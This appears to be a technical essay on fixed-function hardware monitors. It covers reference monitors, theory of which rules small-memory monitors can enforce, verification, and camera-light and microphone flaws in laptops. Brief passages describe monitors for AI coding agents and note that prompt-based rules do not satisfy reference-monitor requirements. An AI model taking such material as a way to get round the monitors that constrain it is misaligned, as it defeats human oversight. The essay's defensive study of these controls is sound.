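# Fixed-function hardware as a trusted monitor of programmable computers

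## Reference monitors and circuits that cannot run programs

A fixed-function hardware monitor is an electronic circuit that checks or limits what a computer does, and that an attacker cannot reprogram through the data it inspects. Some are just a few components that light a lamp whenever a camera has power. Others test every field of every message passing between two networks. Engineers have built them into laptops, particle accelerators, nuclear reactors, military networks and internet routers, and researchers have proposed them for the data centres that run artificial intelligence. The usual alternative is a programmable monitor, meaning software on a processor, such as an antivirus scanner or the part of an operating system that decides which program may open which file. Software costs less to write and change, and it can apply far subtler rules. But a software monitor runs on a computer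 that reads an attacker's input, and the attacker can exploit errors in the software to take control of it.

ClamAV, a free malware scanner from Cisco's Talos group, is a convenient example because its developers document its flaws in detail. It mostly scans email attachments, so strangers choose its input. In July 2026 its developers released fixes for seven numbered flaws, all in code that unpacks or reads a particular file format (ClamAV, 2026). The oldest dated from 2004. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with the AI company Anthropic, had found three of them. SecurityWeek later reported seven more. On 4 December, *Cisco Fixes Antimalware Toolkit* (gHale, 2026) described a further batch that let a remote attacker bypass the scanner's configured limits on files and scanning time.

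Most of these flaws only let an attacker crash the scanner, but files that arrive afterwards go unscanned. Cisco rated the July flaws as more serious on Windows, where the scanner runs with high privileges. According to its advisory, attackers have used similar flaws on Windows to run their own code, though Cisco had no evidence that anyone could do so with these. A year earlier, ClamAV (2025) had fixed an error in its PDF reader that could have let attackers run their own code, but only where an administrator had raised the scanning limits to about a gigabyte.

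A system that cleans dangerous data must first take in that data, which Macadam's *Hardsec* describes as a paradox. One response is to put several different checkers in a row, so that an attacker needs a separate trick for each. The defender then has to buy them all and accept the delay, and Macadam doubts that the attacker's burden grows faster than the defender's. Another is to write software so carefully that no input can compromise it. This remains slow and expensive after decades of work, and the finished program still depends on a processor that may have flaws, as the Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities showed. Macadam proposes building the checker from logic that cannot run programs.

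### Anderson's three requirements

The test that any monitor has to pass comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of an expert panel on the problem. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to subvert the operating system that kept users apart. Confining people to a fixed application would not fully remove the danger, because a dishonest programmer could leave a hidden "trap door" in the application, which a collaborator would open by typing a particular string of characters (Anderson, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, 1972).

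The panel proposed a reference monitor. Its rules can be pictured as a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or program they might try to access. Each cell lists what the user or program in that row may do to the item in that column, such as read, write or execute it, or nothing at all. The monitor checks the table at every access and blocks whatever the cell does not permit. Anderson reserved the term "reference monitor" for the idea and called the working hardware and software a "reference validation mechanism", but later writers mostly use the first term for both.

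Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard. Finally, the monitor must be small enough to be analyzed and tested completely. The panel insisted on this last requirement because trying to break into a system could not show that it was secure. The military already hired "tiger teams" to break into its systems, and no known team had failed. Anderson argued that even if a team did fail, the system's security would still be unknown.

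Honeywell's HIS 635 computer, with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the three requirements, although it had hardware of the right kind. A bounds register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The register worked as designed, but its protection depended on software that could suspend it. To read or print anything, a program had to call GCOS III, most of which ran in a privileged mode that suspended the bounds check. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because the system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

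The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, still repeats the three requirements almost word for word in one of its controls (CSF Tools, *AC-25*). None of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that control, not even the one for high-impact systems. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same requirements to AI agents that read files and run commands for a user, and found that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of them.

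Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, guards and locks protect the equipment, communications are secure and the hardware works. Lee (2018), in *Trustworthy Computing at APL*, uses a thought experiment to describe a regress. If system B monitors system A, then a system C has to monitor B, and so on, until the chain ends in something that people trust without evidence, while it runs, that it works correctly. Engineers call that last element the root of trust. They have to check it thoroughly beforehand because nothing checks it in operation, and a small circuit is much easier to check than an operating system.

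### From gates to processors

How much easier depends on the kind of circuit. Suppose a door has an electric bolt and two key switches, A and B. The simplest rule is that two people must turn their keys at the same moment. A single AND gate enforces this rule, because it outputs 1 and opens the bolt only when both inputs are 1. Anyone can check all four possible input combinations by hand. Circuits made only of gates, with no memory, are called combinational logic. Their output depends only on the present inputs, apart from a brief delay while the signals settle.

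Now suppose the two people cannot come together. The guard turns key A first, and the manager may then open the door with key B. The lock has to store one fact, whether the guard has been, and one bit of memory M is enough. Once a second a clock updates it:

- Open = M AND B
- next M = A OR (M AND NOT B)

Turning A sets the bit, and using B clears it again. The whole behaviour of the lock fits in eight rows.

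| M (guard has been) | A | B | Open | Next M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a finite-state machine, made of combinational logic and a fixed number of stored bits, with a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the table for such a rule has 2^(*k*+*m*) rows for *k* stored bits and *m* input bits. Here that is 2³, or eight.

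The stored bit allows a kind of mistake that the AND gate could not have. If the guard turns key A on Monday and the manager never arrives, the bit is still set on Friday, and key B alone opens the door. According to the essay *sequential and combinational state machines*, a combinational circuit has some time T such that inputs older than T no longer matter, while a circuit with memory may have no such T. Designers therefore want a reset, an input that forces the machine into a known state whatever came before. The lock could have a reset button, or replace its single bit with a countdown from 60 that starts when the guard turns the key. The countdown needs six bits, and the table grows to 256 rows. A computer can still easily check every row, but each added bit doubles the number of rows.

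Suppose next that the owner wants visitors to type their names, a log of who came, and opening hours that change every week. Most engineers would use a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory, and write a program rather than design a circuit of gates. The program is stored in memory as a list of numbers, which the processor fetches and executes one after another. The names that visitors type are also stored as numbers in memory. If the program does not check the length of a name, one that is too long can overwrite the memory that determines which instruction runs next, and the processor may then run instructions chosen by the visitor. The lock might open for everyone and log nothing. A length check fixes that error. Some processors also keep instructions in a separate memory, which helps, but the addresses that determine which instruction runs next are often still stored among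 the data.

No sequence of key turns can do anything like that to the one-bit lock, because every sequence leads to one of the eight rows in its table. The designer may have filled in a row wrongly, as the Monday-to-Friday error shows, and an attacker may find that row, but the attacker can only choose among rows that already exist. Macadam makes this argument about state machines in general, provided that inputs cannot overwrite the table. If an attacker can write to the memory that holds the table, the state machine is programmable again.

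Theorists describe the difference between the two kinds of lock using the Turing machine, a finite-state machine attached to an endless tape that it can read and write. Another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of checking whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing one. A finite-state machine fails once the brackets nest more deeply than it has states to count them, but a Turing machine can keep count on the tape. A real processor has no endless tape, so strictly speaking it is also a finite-state machine and only approximately a Turing machine. But it has far too many states to inspect, since one kilobyte of memory alone allows 2^8192 of them.

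The length of the tape matters less for security than the fact that data on it can become instructions. *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?* (2021) demonstrates this on a universal Turing machine, the theoretical model of a programmable computer. Crafted input makes the machine execute a program hidden in that input, so the problem is not limited to badly written software. There are fairly exact formal results on which rules a monitor can no longer enforce when it has little or no memory.

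### Chips: ASIC, CPLD and FPGA

Engineers usually specify such a circuit in a hardware description language such as VHDL or Verilog, then implement it in silicon. The design of an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is fixed at the factory, which protects it from later changes. But Macadam points out that because ASICs have a high upfront cost and cannot be patched, designers tend to add settings that software can adjust later, which means compromised software can adjust them too.

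A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, lets a designer build a circuit without having a new chip manufactured. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Hardware-Based Security (HardSec)* describes it as an array of programmable logic blocks with reconfigurable connections between them. In most designs each block holds a small truth table much like the one above, so two blocks and one storage bit would make the guard-and-manager lock. A file called the bitstream fills in the tables and sets the connections. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload the bitstream at every start. A complex programmable logic device, or CPLD, is a similar but smaller and simpler device that usually keeps its configuration without power.

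A bitstream sets up the circuit and is not used again, so no processor steps through it while the monitor works. It does look like a program, and people write and test it much as they do software. VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, notes the resemblance in a study of FPGAs for nuclear plants, but adds that the finished product is hardware with no operating system underneath. A faulty design tool can produce a faulty circuit from a correct description, so the design tools belong to the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must all work correctly for a security claim to hold.

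Because an FPGA is field-programmable, an attacker might try to reconfigure it. Doing so requires access to particular connections on the chip, and Armada International's *Minimizing Risk with FPGAs and Hardware-Based Security* explains that careful designers isolate these connections from the data path so that the circuit cannot change while it runs. Macadam asks for physically separate wiring, with a management network that an attacker on the data side cannot reach. Without that separation, an attacker who gains control of the configuration can also control the monitor, as researchers found with a Cisco security chip.

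An engineer can also lose this advantage by building a processor inside the FPGA. An FPGA has room for a "soft" CPU, a whole processor made from its logic blocks, and using one is tempting because software is easier to write than hardware descriptions. Macadam rules this out for a security checker because the soft CPU brings back the programmable machine that the FPGA was there to replace. If one block of a larger design contains a soft CPU, that block is a programmable monitor, but an attacker who takes it over still cannot rewire the connections or alter the neighbouring blocks, and a separate check later in the design goes on working.

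### Where the monitor sits

Anderson's second requirement, that the system always invoke the monitor, depends mostly on where the monitor sits. A monitor in the path of an action receives each request and either passes it on or stops it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this in software for AI agents that write code. It intercepts each request to the operating system before the kernel carries it out, so a refused operation never takes effect. Position alone does not satisfy the other requirements. AgentBouncer uses a language model to decide cases its fixed rules don't cover, and nobody can analyse a language model completely. A monitor in the path also adds delay, and its designer has to choose whether it blocks everything or lets everything through when it breaks.

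A monitor beside the path receives a copy of the signals and raises an alarm. It slows nothing down and is easier to add to an existing machine, but the action has usually happened by the time it reacts, and it can check only the signals on the wires it taps. Lee describes an early design from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In 2000 the US National Security Agency was experimenting with a single PC that would handle both classified and unclassified networks. The laboratory wrote software to inspect the PC's memory at intervals, then noticed that malicious code could keep the software from running, so it designed a separate, very simple hardware box to check that the inspections took place on time. Nobody built the box, partly because of reluctance to add custom hardware to a commercial computer.

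The remaining position for the monitor is on the line that carries power, or permission to act, to the dangerous part. For an electric bolt, this could be a switch in the supply wire that a guard in another room must hold closed. While the switch is open, an attacker who has taken over the lock's microcontroller still can't open the door, because the bolt needs current to move. Engineers call this an interlock, and it comes close to meeting the second requirement by physics alone, provided that no other wire feeds the bolt. It is crude, though, because while the guard holds the switch closed, an intruder can use the current as well as the manager can. The designer also has to decide what should happen if a wire breaks. In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to the safe state. For a vault, that means the bolt stays shut when the current fails, but for a room that people may need to escape during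 a fire, it means the bolt opens.

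## What a monitor with little or no memory can enforce

The one-bit door lock could enforce a rule about order, but the AND gate could not. To work out in general which rules a circuit can enforce, theorists first define "rule" precisely. They list the actions a system can take, such as reading a file or sending a message, and treat each run of the system as a sequence of these actions. A rule, or policy, is the set of sequences that the owner allows. "Never send after reading the secret file" allows *send, send, read, read* and excludes every sequence in which a send follows a read. The monitor receives the actions one at a time and has to keep the run inside the set.

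### Halting, holding back and inserting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors that can only watch each step a system takes and halt it before a forbidden one, as firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor do. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce at most safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, and any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation.

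"Every payment is followed by a delivery" is not a safety property, because a payment alone breaks the rule but a subsequent delivery satisfies it. If the monitor allows the payment, the seller may stop before delivering. Blocking the payment would prevent this, but it would also block every honest sale. A halting monitor can't make a paid seller deliver, though it can stop the seller from doing anything else.

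The monitor also cannot enforce strict secrecy. Suppose a program with access to a salary file prints the number 7. Whether this leaks anything depends on what the program would have printed if the salaries had been different, and a single run does not show that. The monitor can only enforce a cruder rule that prevents the leak, such as forbidding all printing once the program has opened the file, which also blocks harmless printing.

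Some safety properties are unenforceable as well. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it, because the clock keeps running after the monitor halts the system, and the user only waits longer. Schneider points out that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts the system's steps instead of seconds, since a halted system takes no steps.

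The theorem has two other consequences that matter to circuit designers. Monitors connected in series enforce all their rules, so a designer can split a complicated policy among small circuits and check each one separately. A monitor that is stricter than the rule still enforces it, so even a circuit whose output is stuck at "block" enforces every rule that a halting monitor can enforce.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) excludes that useless monitor by requiring monitors to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if it lets out only allowed sequences, and transparent if it also leaves allowed sequences unchanged. The stuck circuit is sound but not transparent. The paper's "edit automaton" can do more than halt the system. It can suppress an action or insert one of its own, which is enough to enforce the payment rule.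 It holds the payment back while reporting to the system that the payment went through, and releases it when the delivery arrives. If no delivery comes, the payment never takes effect. Databases use the same method for transactions.

The method works for rules that a lawful run satisfies repeatedly, as it satisfies the payment rule after each delivery. Ligatti and colleagues call these rules infinite renewal properties. An endless run is lawful under such a rule exactly when the part completed so far is lawful at infinitely many points. "Every file that a program opens, it eventually closes" is not an infinite renewal property if two files can be open together. A program might always open the next file before closing the last. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never safely release what it was holding.

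A monitor can't hold back some actions. For example, it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. In hardware, holding data back also takes storage. A circuit that keeps a 1,500-byte network packet until the checksum at its end has arrived needs a 12,000-bit buffer. When the buffer is full, the circuit has to refuse new data, discard some, or let some through unchecked. A designer can at least keep the buffer's contents out of the decision logic, so that only a few bits determine whether the packet passes.

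### How much memory a rule needs

Schneider allowed his monitors infinitely many states, though he expected real policies to need only modest storage. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, sorted policies by the information a monitor must keep. The most demanding policies may need the full history of the run. A monitor with a single state can enforce the least demanding ones, which Fong calls memoryless. He proved that a monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce strictly more policies.

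A practical way to count the bits a monitor needs is to group the histories that the policy allows. Two histories belong in different groups if some continuation is allowed after one and forbidden after the other, because the monitor must then be in a different state after each. Otherwise they belong in the same group, because a single state will do for both. The monitor needs one state per group, and *k* bits can store up to 2^*k* states.

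A combinational circuit stores no bits and so has only one state. It can enforce only rules about its present input, which means it allows any sequence of individually acceptable actions. These rules can still be elaborate. If a 64-bit command arrives on 64 wires at once, the circuit can check the command's type, compare its address with two limits and require every unused bit to be zero. But it can't limit how many times an action occurs or require one action to come after another. It also can't keep a machine stopped, because its output returns to "permit" as soon as the bad command leaves the wires. Holding the stop until somebody resets it takes one bit of memory.

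A monitor can sometimes do without memory because its input already includes the history it needs. Fong notes that the memory a policy needs depends heavily on what counts as an action, and that attaching a time index to each action changes the result. If every message carries a serial number, a combinational circuit can enforce a limit of 1,000 messages by refusing any message numbered above 1,000. This works only if a trusted component writes the numbers, because an attacker could otherwise label every message "1".

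"Never send after reading the secret" is Schneider's own example, and it needs one bit, R, which records whether a read has happened:

- Permit = NOT (Send AND (R OR Read))
- next R = R OR Read

In Schneider's model, actions come one at a time, but in a real circuit a read and a send may arrive in the same clock cycle, which is why Read also appears in the first line. Nothing in these equations clears R, so the designer has to add a reset and decide who controls it. If an attacker can restart the monitor while the computer still holds the secret, R returns to 0 and the computer can send the secret out. Schneider also warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the rule covers only those that the designer has found and connected to the Send wire.

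To enforce a limit of 1,000 messages, the monitor has to distinguish 1,001 counts, from 0 to 1,000. Nine bits give only 512 states, so the counter needs ten. The limit also partly protects against leaks that the monitor can't rule out. If the circuit permits 16 different commands, the choice among them can carry four bits per message, or about 4,000 bits over the run. The sender may leak more through timing, a covert channel that the counter doesn't address.

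A monitor that checks whether brackets match needs a separate state for every depth of nesting, so no circuit can handle unlimited depth. With one kind of bracket, a depth limit of 255 leaves 256 possible depths, which fit in eight bits. The data format JSON has both square and curly brackets, so a monitor has to store the kind of every open bracket to match each closing one. That takes 256 bits at the same depth limit.

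Some rules about the past don't depend on order. Fong's "shallow history" monitors store which actions have happened but not their sequence. They can enforce the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has opened one bank's files may not open a competitor's. They can't enforce a policy that allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, and their beginnings. Under that policy, the next action must be *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*, but the monitor has stored the same set, {*a*, *b*}, in both cases. If it permits *c* after *ab*, it also permits *c* after *ba*.

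| Rule | What the circuit stores | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys turned at the same moment | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Never send after reading the secret | Whether a read has happened | 2 | 1 |
| One consultant, at most one of 20 rival banks | Which bank, if any | 21 | 5 |
| One kind of bracket, at most 255 deep | The depth | 256 | 8 |
| At most 1,000 messages | The count | 1,001 | 10 |
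| Two kinds of bracket, at most 255 deep | The kind of every open bracket | 2^256 − 1 | 256 |
| Brackets with no depth limit | The depth | Infinite | No number is enough |

### Checking the monitor itself

Anderson's third requirement was that people can analyse the monitor completely. No general method can do this for monitors written as programs because, by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can answer a question about behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. One such question is whether a monitor ever permits a forbidden message. For any program P, someone could write a monitor that first runs P and then, if P finishes, permits the forbidden message. A method that always answered the question correctly would therefore also determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every P. Engineers can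 still prove particular programs correct, often at great expense, but they have no procedure that is sure to work for every program.

Even a table of access rights like Anderson's can be undecidable in this way. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1976 proof by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman about systems in which users' commands can add rows, columns and rights to the table. They showed that no algorithm can always determine whether a given right will ever appear in a given cell, because such a table can imitate a Turing machine, with users serving as the cells of the tape and rights as the symbols on it. The construction was deliberately artificial, and it needs a table that can grow without limit, so it would not work with a table of fixed size in a chip.

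A monitor without memory has a finite number of possible inputs to check. Suppose it should pass an eight-bit speed setting only if the setting is 100 or less, but the designer has connected only the lower seven wires. The monitor then treats 128 as 0 and passes every setting from 128 to 228. A tester who tried only the settings from 0 to 127 would find nothing wrong. To check the design, an engineer adds a second circuit that outputs 1 whenever the setting is above 100, and connects both outputs to an AND gate. The gate outputs 1 only when the monitor passes a forbidden setting. Programs called SAT solvers can determine whether any input makes this happen, which is a satisfiability problem. They either find such an input, such as 128, or prove that none exists.

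Stored bits make a rule harder to verify, because a forbidden output may appear only after a long series of inputs. One common method is to find a condition that should hold in every state, such as "the count is at most 1,000". The engineer then uses the solver to check that the condition holds after a reset, that no single input can lead from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't, and that the circuit can't permit a forbidden message while it holds. Each check involves at most one tick of the clock, but if all three pass, the rule holds for runs of any length.

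An engineer can also test every input on the finished chip. This catches faults introduced by the design tools or the factory, which a check of the design alone would miss, and nuclear regulators have such a test criterion. But the number of tests doubles with every input bit. A circuit with 32 input bits needs 2^32 tests, or about 4.3 billion, which take about seven minutes at 10 million a second. With 64 bits, testing would take about 585 years even at a billion tests a second. If the rule splits into two separate rules on 32 bits each, and the two circuits share no wires or stored bits, the engineer can test each half separately and finish in about nine seconds at that billion-a-second rate. The tests cover stored bits only if the engineer can also put the circuit into each of its states.

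SAT solvers are often much faster than trying every case because real circuits have structure they can exploit, but they may not be in the worst case. Until recently, many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables *n*. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, the new algorithm's running time scales roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*).

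That is a major result in theory, but it changes little for someone checking a monitor. Turning a circuit into a 3SAT problem usually adds about one variable for each gate, so a circuit with 64 input bits and 10,000 gates has an *n* of about 10,000. The formula leaves out constants, but taken at face value it gives a number of steps with more than a thousand digits. Trying all 2^64 inputs takes a number of steps with only 20 digits. The refutation does remove a reason to doubt that a much better algorithm exists. P versus NP remains open, so nobody knows whether some method could solve every satisfiability problem in polynomial time. Cryptography depends on some problems being hard, but this kind of monitor does not, and a faster solver would only make its circuit easier to check.

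### Weird machines, and three objections

The case for simple circuits is that people can examine all of their behaviour, while flawed software may behave in ways its designers never considered. The security researcher Thomas Dullien made the point about software precise. Programmers writing a mail server, for example, have in mind a finite-state machine whose states all mean something. The program imitates that machine on a processor with vastly more states, most of which correspond to nothing the programmers intended. A flaw can let crafted input push the processor into one of these meaningless states. The program's instructions then keep transforming that state, and the attacker steers the result with further input. This is called a weird machine. Dullien did not conclude that every flaw is exploitable. As Collins and colleagues summarise his argument, it is possible under specific constraints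 to show that some classes of weird machine do not exist.

A circuit can have unintended states too, but a designer can check them all, which nobody could do for a mail server's processor. The ten-bit message counter has 1,024 states and uses 1,001, which leaves 23. Suppose an electrical disturbance sets the count to 1,010. If the circuit blocks messages only when the count equals 1,000, the counter continues to 1,023, returns to zero, and permits another 1,014 messages in total. If the circuit instead blocks messages at any count of 1,000 or more, it permits no more messages.

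Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus, the founders of language-theoretic security, applied similar reasoning to input. They treat the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, like the correctly bracketed texts above. A program should check that the whole input belongs to the language before acting on any part of it, and the language should be simple enough for a weak machine to check. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, came from a missing check. A message stated the length of its own contents, and OpenSSL used that number without comparing it with what had arrived, so its replies could include private data from neighbouring memory. The fix was to make the comparison, which in hardware takes a counter and a comparator. Complex formats are harder to guard because the monitor and the receiver have to interpret each input in the same way,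 and for sufficiently complex grammars no algorithm can determine whether two grammars describe the same language.

A simple circuit can still be incorrect. The speed circuit with the missing wire has no memory and no weird machine, yet it passes 101 forbidden settings. Collins and colleagues compare two programs built from the same OpenSSL functions, argue that both are Turing-complete, and conclude that "Turing completeness alone says nothing about correctness". One program is a server that should release private data only over a strongly encrypted connection. It checks the encryption once, at the start, and stores the result. The older version of the protocol lets the two sides change their encryption later, and the server goes on releasing data after a change to a weak method. The other program repeats the check at every read and detects the change.

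The test used a server written to be vulnerable and an OpenSSL version that no longer receives security updates. The proof of Turing-completeness is only a sketch that identifies the necessary parts without assembling them into a working computer. This weakness hardly affects the conclusion about correctness, because the server's mistake needs almost no computing power. A single stored bit went out of date. A hardware monitor that stored the same bit and never updated it would fail just as the door lock did when Monday's key turn still counted on Friday.

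A correct circuit can also fail because of what surrounds it. In *Coherent Minimisation*, Ghica and Al-Zobaidi (2012) describe a compiler that turns programs into circuits. Their example circuit shows 0 on one display, adds 1, shows 1 on a second display and then outputs 1. If the second display signals that it has finished before the circuit has started it, the circuit skips the addition and outputs 0. The compiler made no error, but the circuit relies on the displays to follow the protocol. They fix this with a finite-state monitor that resets the circuit when signals arrive out of order. The kind of protocol they use covers only the order of signals, so it can require two inputs before each output but can't require the output to be their sum.

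Another objection is that data may satisfy every rule of the monitor and still exploit the receiver. A circuit can confirm that an image file has a legal header and a plausible size, but the file may still trigger an error in the program that displays it. The circuit has worked correctly, because its rules cover only the format. Simpler formats help because they leave the receiver's software less to misread, so Macadam's hardsec design converts files into simpler forms. But the security claim then covers the receiver as well, so the receiver is part of the trusted computing base.

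The last objection is that a fixed monitor could become part of a computer if an attacker controlled a memory that both received its outputs and supplied its inputs. A processor is also made of combinational logic joined in a loop with memory, and every gate in it is fixed. It is programmable because the contents of the memory determine what the logic does next, and the logic then changes the memory. This has happened with a real protection mechanism. When a program uses a memory address, circuits in an ordinary processor check tables to see whether the access is allowed, and raise a page fault if it isn't. Collins and colleagues cite work by Bangert and colleagues showing that manipulating these tables is enough to compute without executing any ordinary instructions.

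How much damage such a loop does depends on the rule. Suppose a combinational filter passes only 16 harmless commands, and an attacker feeds its output back through a memory a million times. The attacker may compute something this way, but every command that leaves the filter is still one of the 16. A rule that applies to each input separately survives any loop, provided every command has to pass the filter and the rule is built into the gates. It fails if stored in a table that the loop can change, as the page tables were. A rule about history also needs its stored bits protected, since an attacker who can write to the message counter can reset it to zero whenever it reaches 1,000. Schneider's theory assumes that the monitored system cannot write to the monitor's state or to the rules that update it.

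## Camera lights and microphone cut-offs in laptops

Laptops contain some of the smallest monitors in wide use. A light beside the camera should be on whenever the camera records, and in many Apple laptops a circuit disconnects the microphone when the lid is closed. Both rules depend only on the present state of the machine, so in principle neither needs any memory:

- Light on = Camera recording
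- Microphone connected = NOT Lid closed

A plain wire could enforce the rule for the light, and a single inverter could enforce the rule for the microphone. These should be the easiest monitors to trust because they have so little circuitry to get wrong, yet *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that an ordinary program could record video with the light off on a class of older Apple computers.

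### The light on the iSight camera

The camera was the first iSight that Apple built into its computers. It came in the iMac G5 and in early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until about 2008. Brocker and Checkoway made no claim about later models. In 2008, the Lower Merion school district in Pennsylvania gave its students MacBooks with this camera. Over the next 18 months, officials captured more than 30,000 images through the cameras, using a feature meant for tracking stolen laptops. The first sign was the green light, which worked as intended and came on briefly at every picture, but could not prevent the pictures from being taken.

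The camera had two main chips. An image sensor produced the pictures, and a microcontroller passed them to the computer. The microcontroller ran firmware, the software inside a device, and used one of its outputs to signal the sensor to go on standby. The designers connected the light to the same output. The light came on whenever the firmware took the sensor off standby, and the firmware could not turn the light off without sending the sensor back to standby.

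| Signal from the microcontroller | Sensor, as the designers intended | Sensor, if set to ignore the signal | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Stopped | May be recording | Off |
| Run | Recording | May be recording | On |

The designers overlooked the sensor's own settings, which the firmware could change. Some of them determined whether the sensor responded to the standby signal. When the sensor was set not to respond, the signal controlled only the light. Any program on the computer could replace the firmware without administrator rights, so malware could film the user with the light off. It could also make the camera act as a keyboard and type commands, which let the malware escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to confine untrusted software.

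Even people who spied on victims through webcams and wanted to disable the light had believed that nobody could. Brocker and Checkoway quote a forum where such users assured one another that the light was "built into the hardware".

The researchers reported the flaw to Apple in July 2013, and Apple did not tell them of any plan to fix it. They wrote a defence, an operating system extension that blocks attempts to replace the firmware. An attacker must first gain administrator rights to get past it, but malware with those rights can alter the operating system and remove the block. The researchers concluded that the proper repair had to be in hardware.

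### What a monitor has to sense

The wire to the light never failed, so the light was always on when the standby signal was off. But the owner wanted the light to be on whenever the camera recorded, which also requires that the camera never record during standby. An engineer could test the wire completely by checking both of its states, but this would not test the second condition, which concerns the sensor. Because the firmware could make the camera record during standby, it was part of the trusted computing base, even though the designers had added the wire so that nobody would need to trust the firmware.

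A correct gate therefore proves nothing about the danger if the monitored system supplies its input. The monitor has to sense the dangerous quantity itself, or something that the danger cannot occur without. A sensor can record during standby if its settings allow it, but it cannot record without power. (A circuit that watches a computer's memory faces a related problem if it can see only part of that memory.)

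Switches that only send a request have the same weakness. In the comments on *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (Schneier on Security, 2026), one reader recalls a laptop with a Wi-Fi switch that its maker called a hardware switch. After the reader installed Linux, the software could turn Wi-Fi on and off regardless of the switch's position. Another reader points out that the "lock" tab on an SD card is only a request that the computer not write to the card.

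Brocker and Checkoway suggest several safer ways to wire a camera light. One output can switch both the light and the power to the light-sensitive part of the sensor, so that neither comes on alone. The output can instead hold the whole sensor in reset while the light is off. This erases the sensor's settings, which must be reloaded before each recording, causing a slight delay. A third option is to turn on the light whenever the sensor's output wires carry the signals that mark each frame or line of a picture, with a timer to keep it lit between them. The researchers warn that firmware can often change what those signals mean, just as it could with standby, even though monitoring them looks like the most direct way to detect recording.

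Power is the better input because firmware can't redefine it. The light can come on when the sensor has power but isn't recording, but this error is safe. A light wired this way also comes on when the owner of a stolen laptop may want to photograph the thief without warning. Brocker and Checkoway consider this a much better reason for hidden recording than a user's dislike of the light, but any setting that lets the owner turn off the light also lets malware do so.

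Some makers did not tie the light to the sensor. Konovalov (2024) found in *Lights Out* that on the ThinkPad X230, an old Lenovo laptop, the camera's firmware controlled the light, and software on the laptop could replace that firmware. Lenovo replied that its cameras have checked a digital signature on new firmware since 2019. Konovalov approves of such checks but does not think they are enough, because signed firmware may contain a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the camera. He advises manufacturers to keep the light on whenever the sensor has power. A light can also fail without an attacker. Lenovo warns that on one of its external webcams, signing in to Windows by face during a recording may turn off the light while the camera continues to record.

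Apple now states in *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* that the camera cannot activate unless the light also turns on. The most detailed account of how this works comes from an anonymous Hacker News commenter who, in a reply to varenc, claimed to have been Apple's security architect for the feature. According to this account, Apple redesigned the light after the 2014 study, and a custom power chip now powers the light whenever the camera sensor has any power. Software can adjust the brightness, but fixed connections in the chip set a minimum that keeps the light visible.

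The chip also contains a counter that keeps the light on for about three seconds, because a camera can take a picture too quickly for anyone to notice the light flash. The counter makes the chip a small finite-state machine. An attacker can't shorten the three seconds by cutting the chip's power, because that would also turn off the computer's main processor.

Another commenter objected that no independent researcher had confirmed any of this by examining the hardware, and the self-described architect agreed that readers had no reason to trust it. The account is at least consistent with the lesson of the iSight. The self-described architect also warned that a sensor's own "active" signal is not a foolproof way to drive a light, even with no firmware in between. A third participant worried about pictures taken while nobody is at the screen to see the three seconds of light.

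### Cutting off the microphone

A microphone cut-off works even if nobody is watching for a warning light. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a cut-off in all Apple laptops with Apple's own processors and in Intel models with its T2 security chip. Closing the lid disconnects the microphone, even if software requests sound.

| Lid closed | Software requests sound | Microphone delivers sound |
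|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

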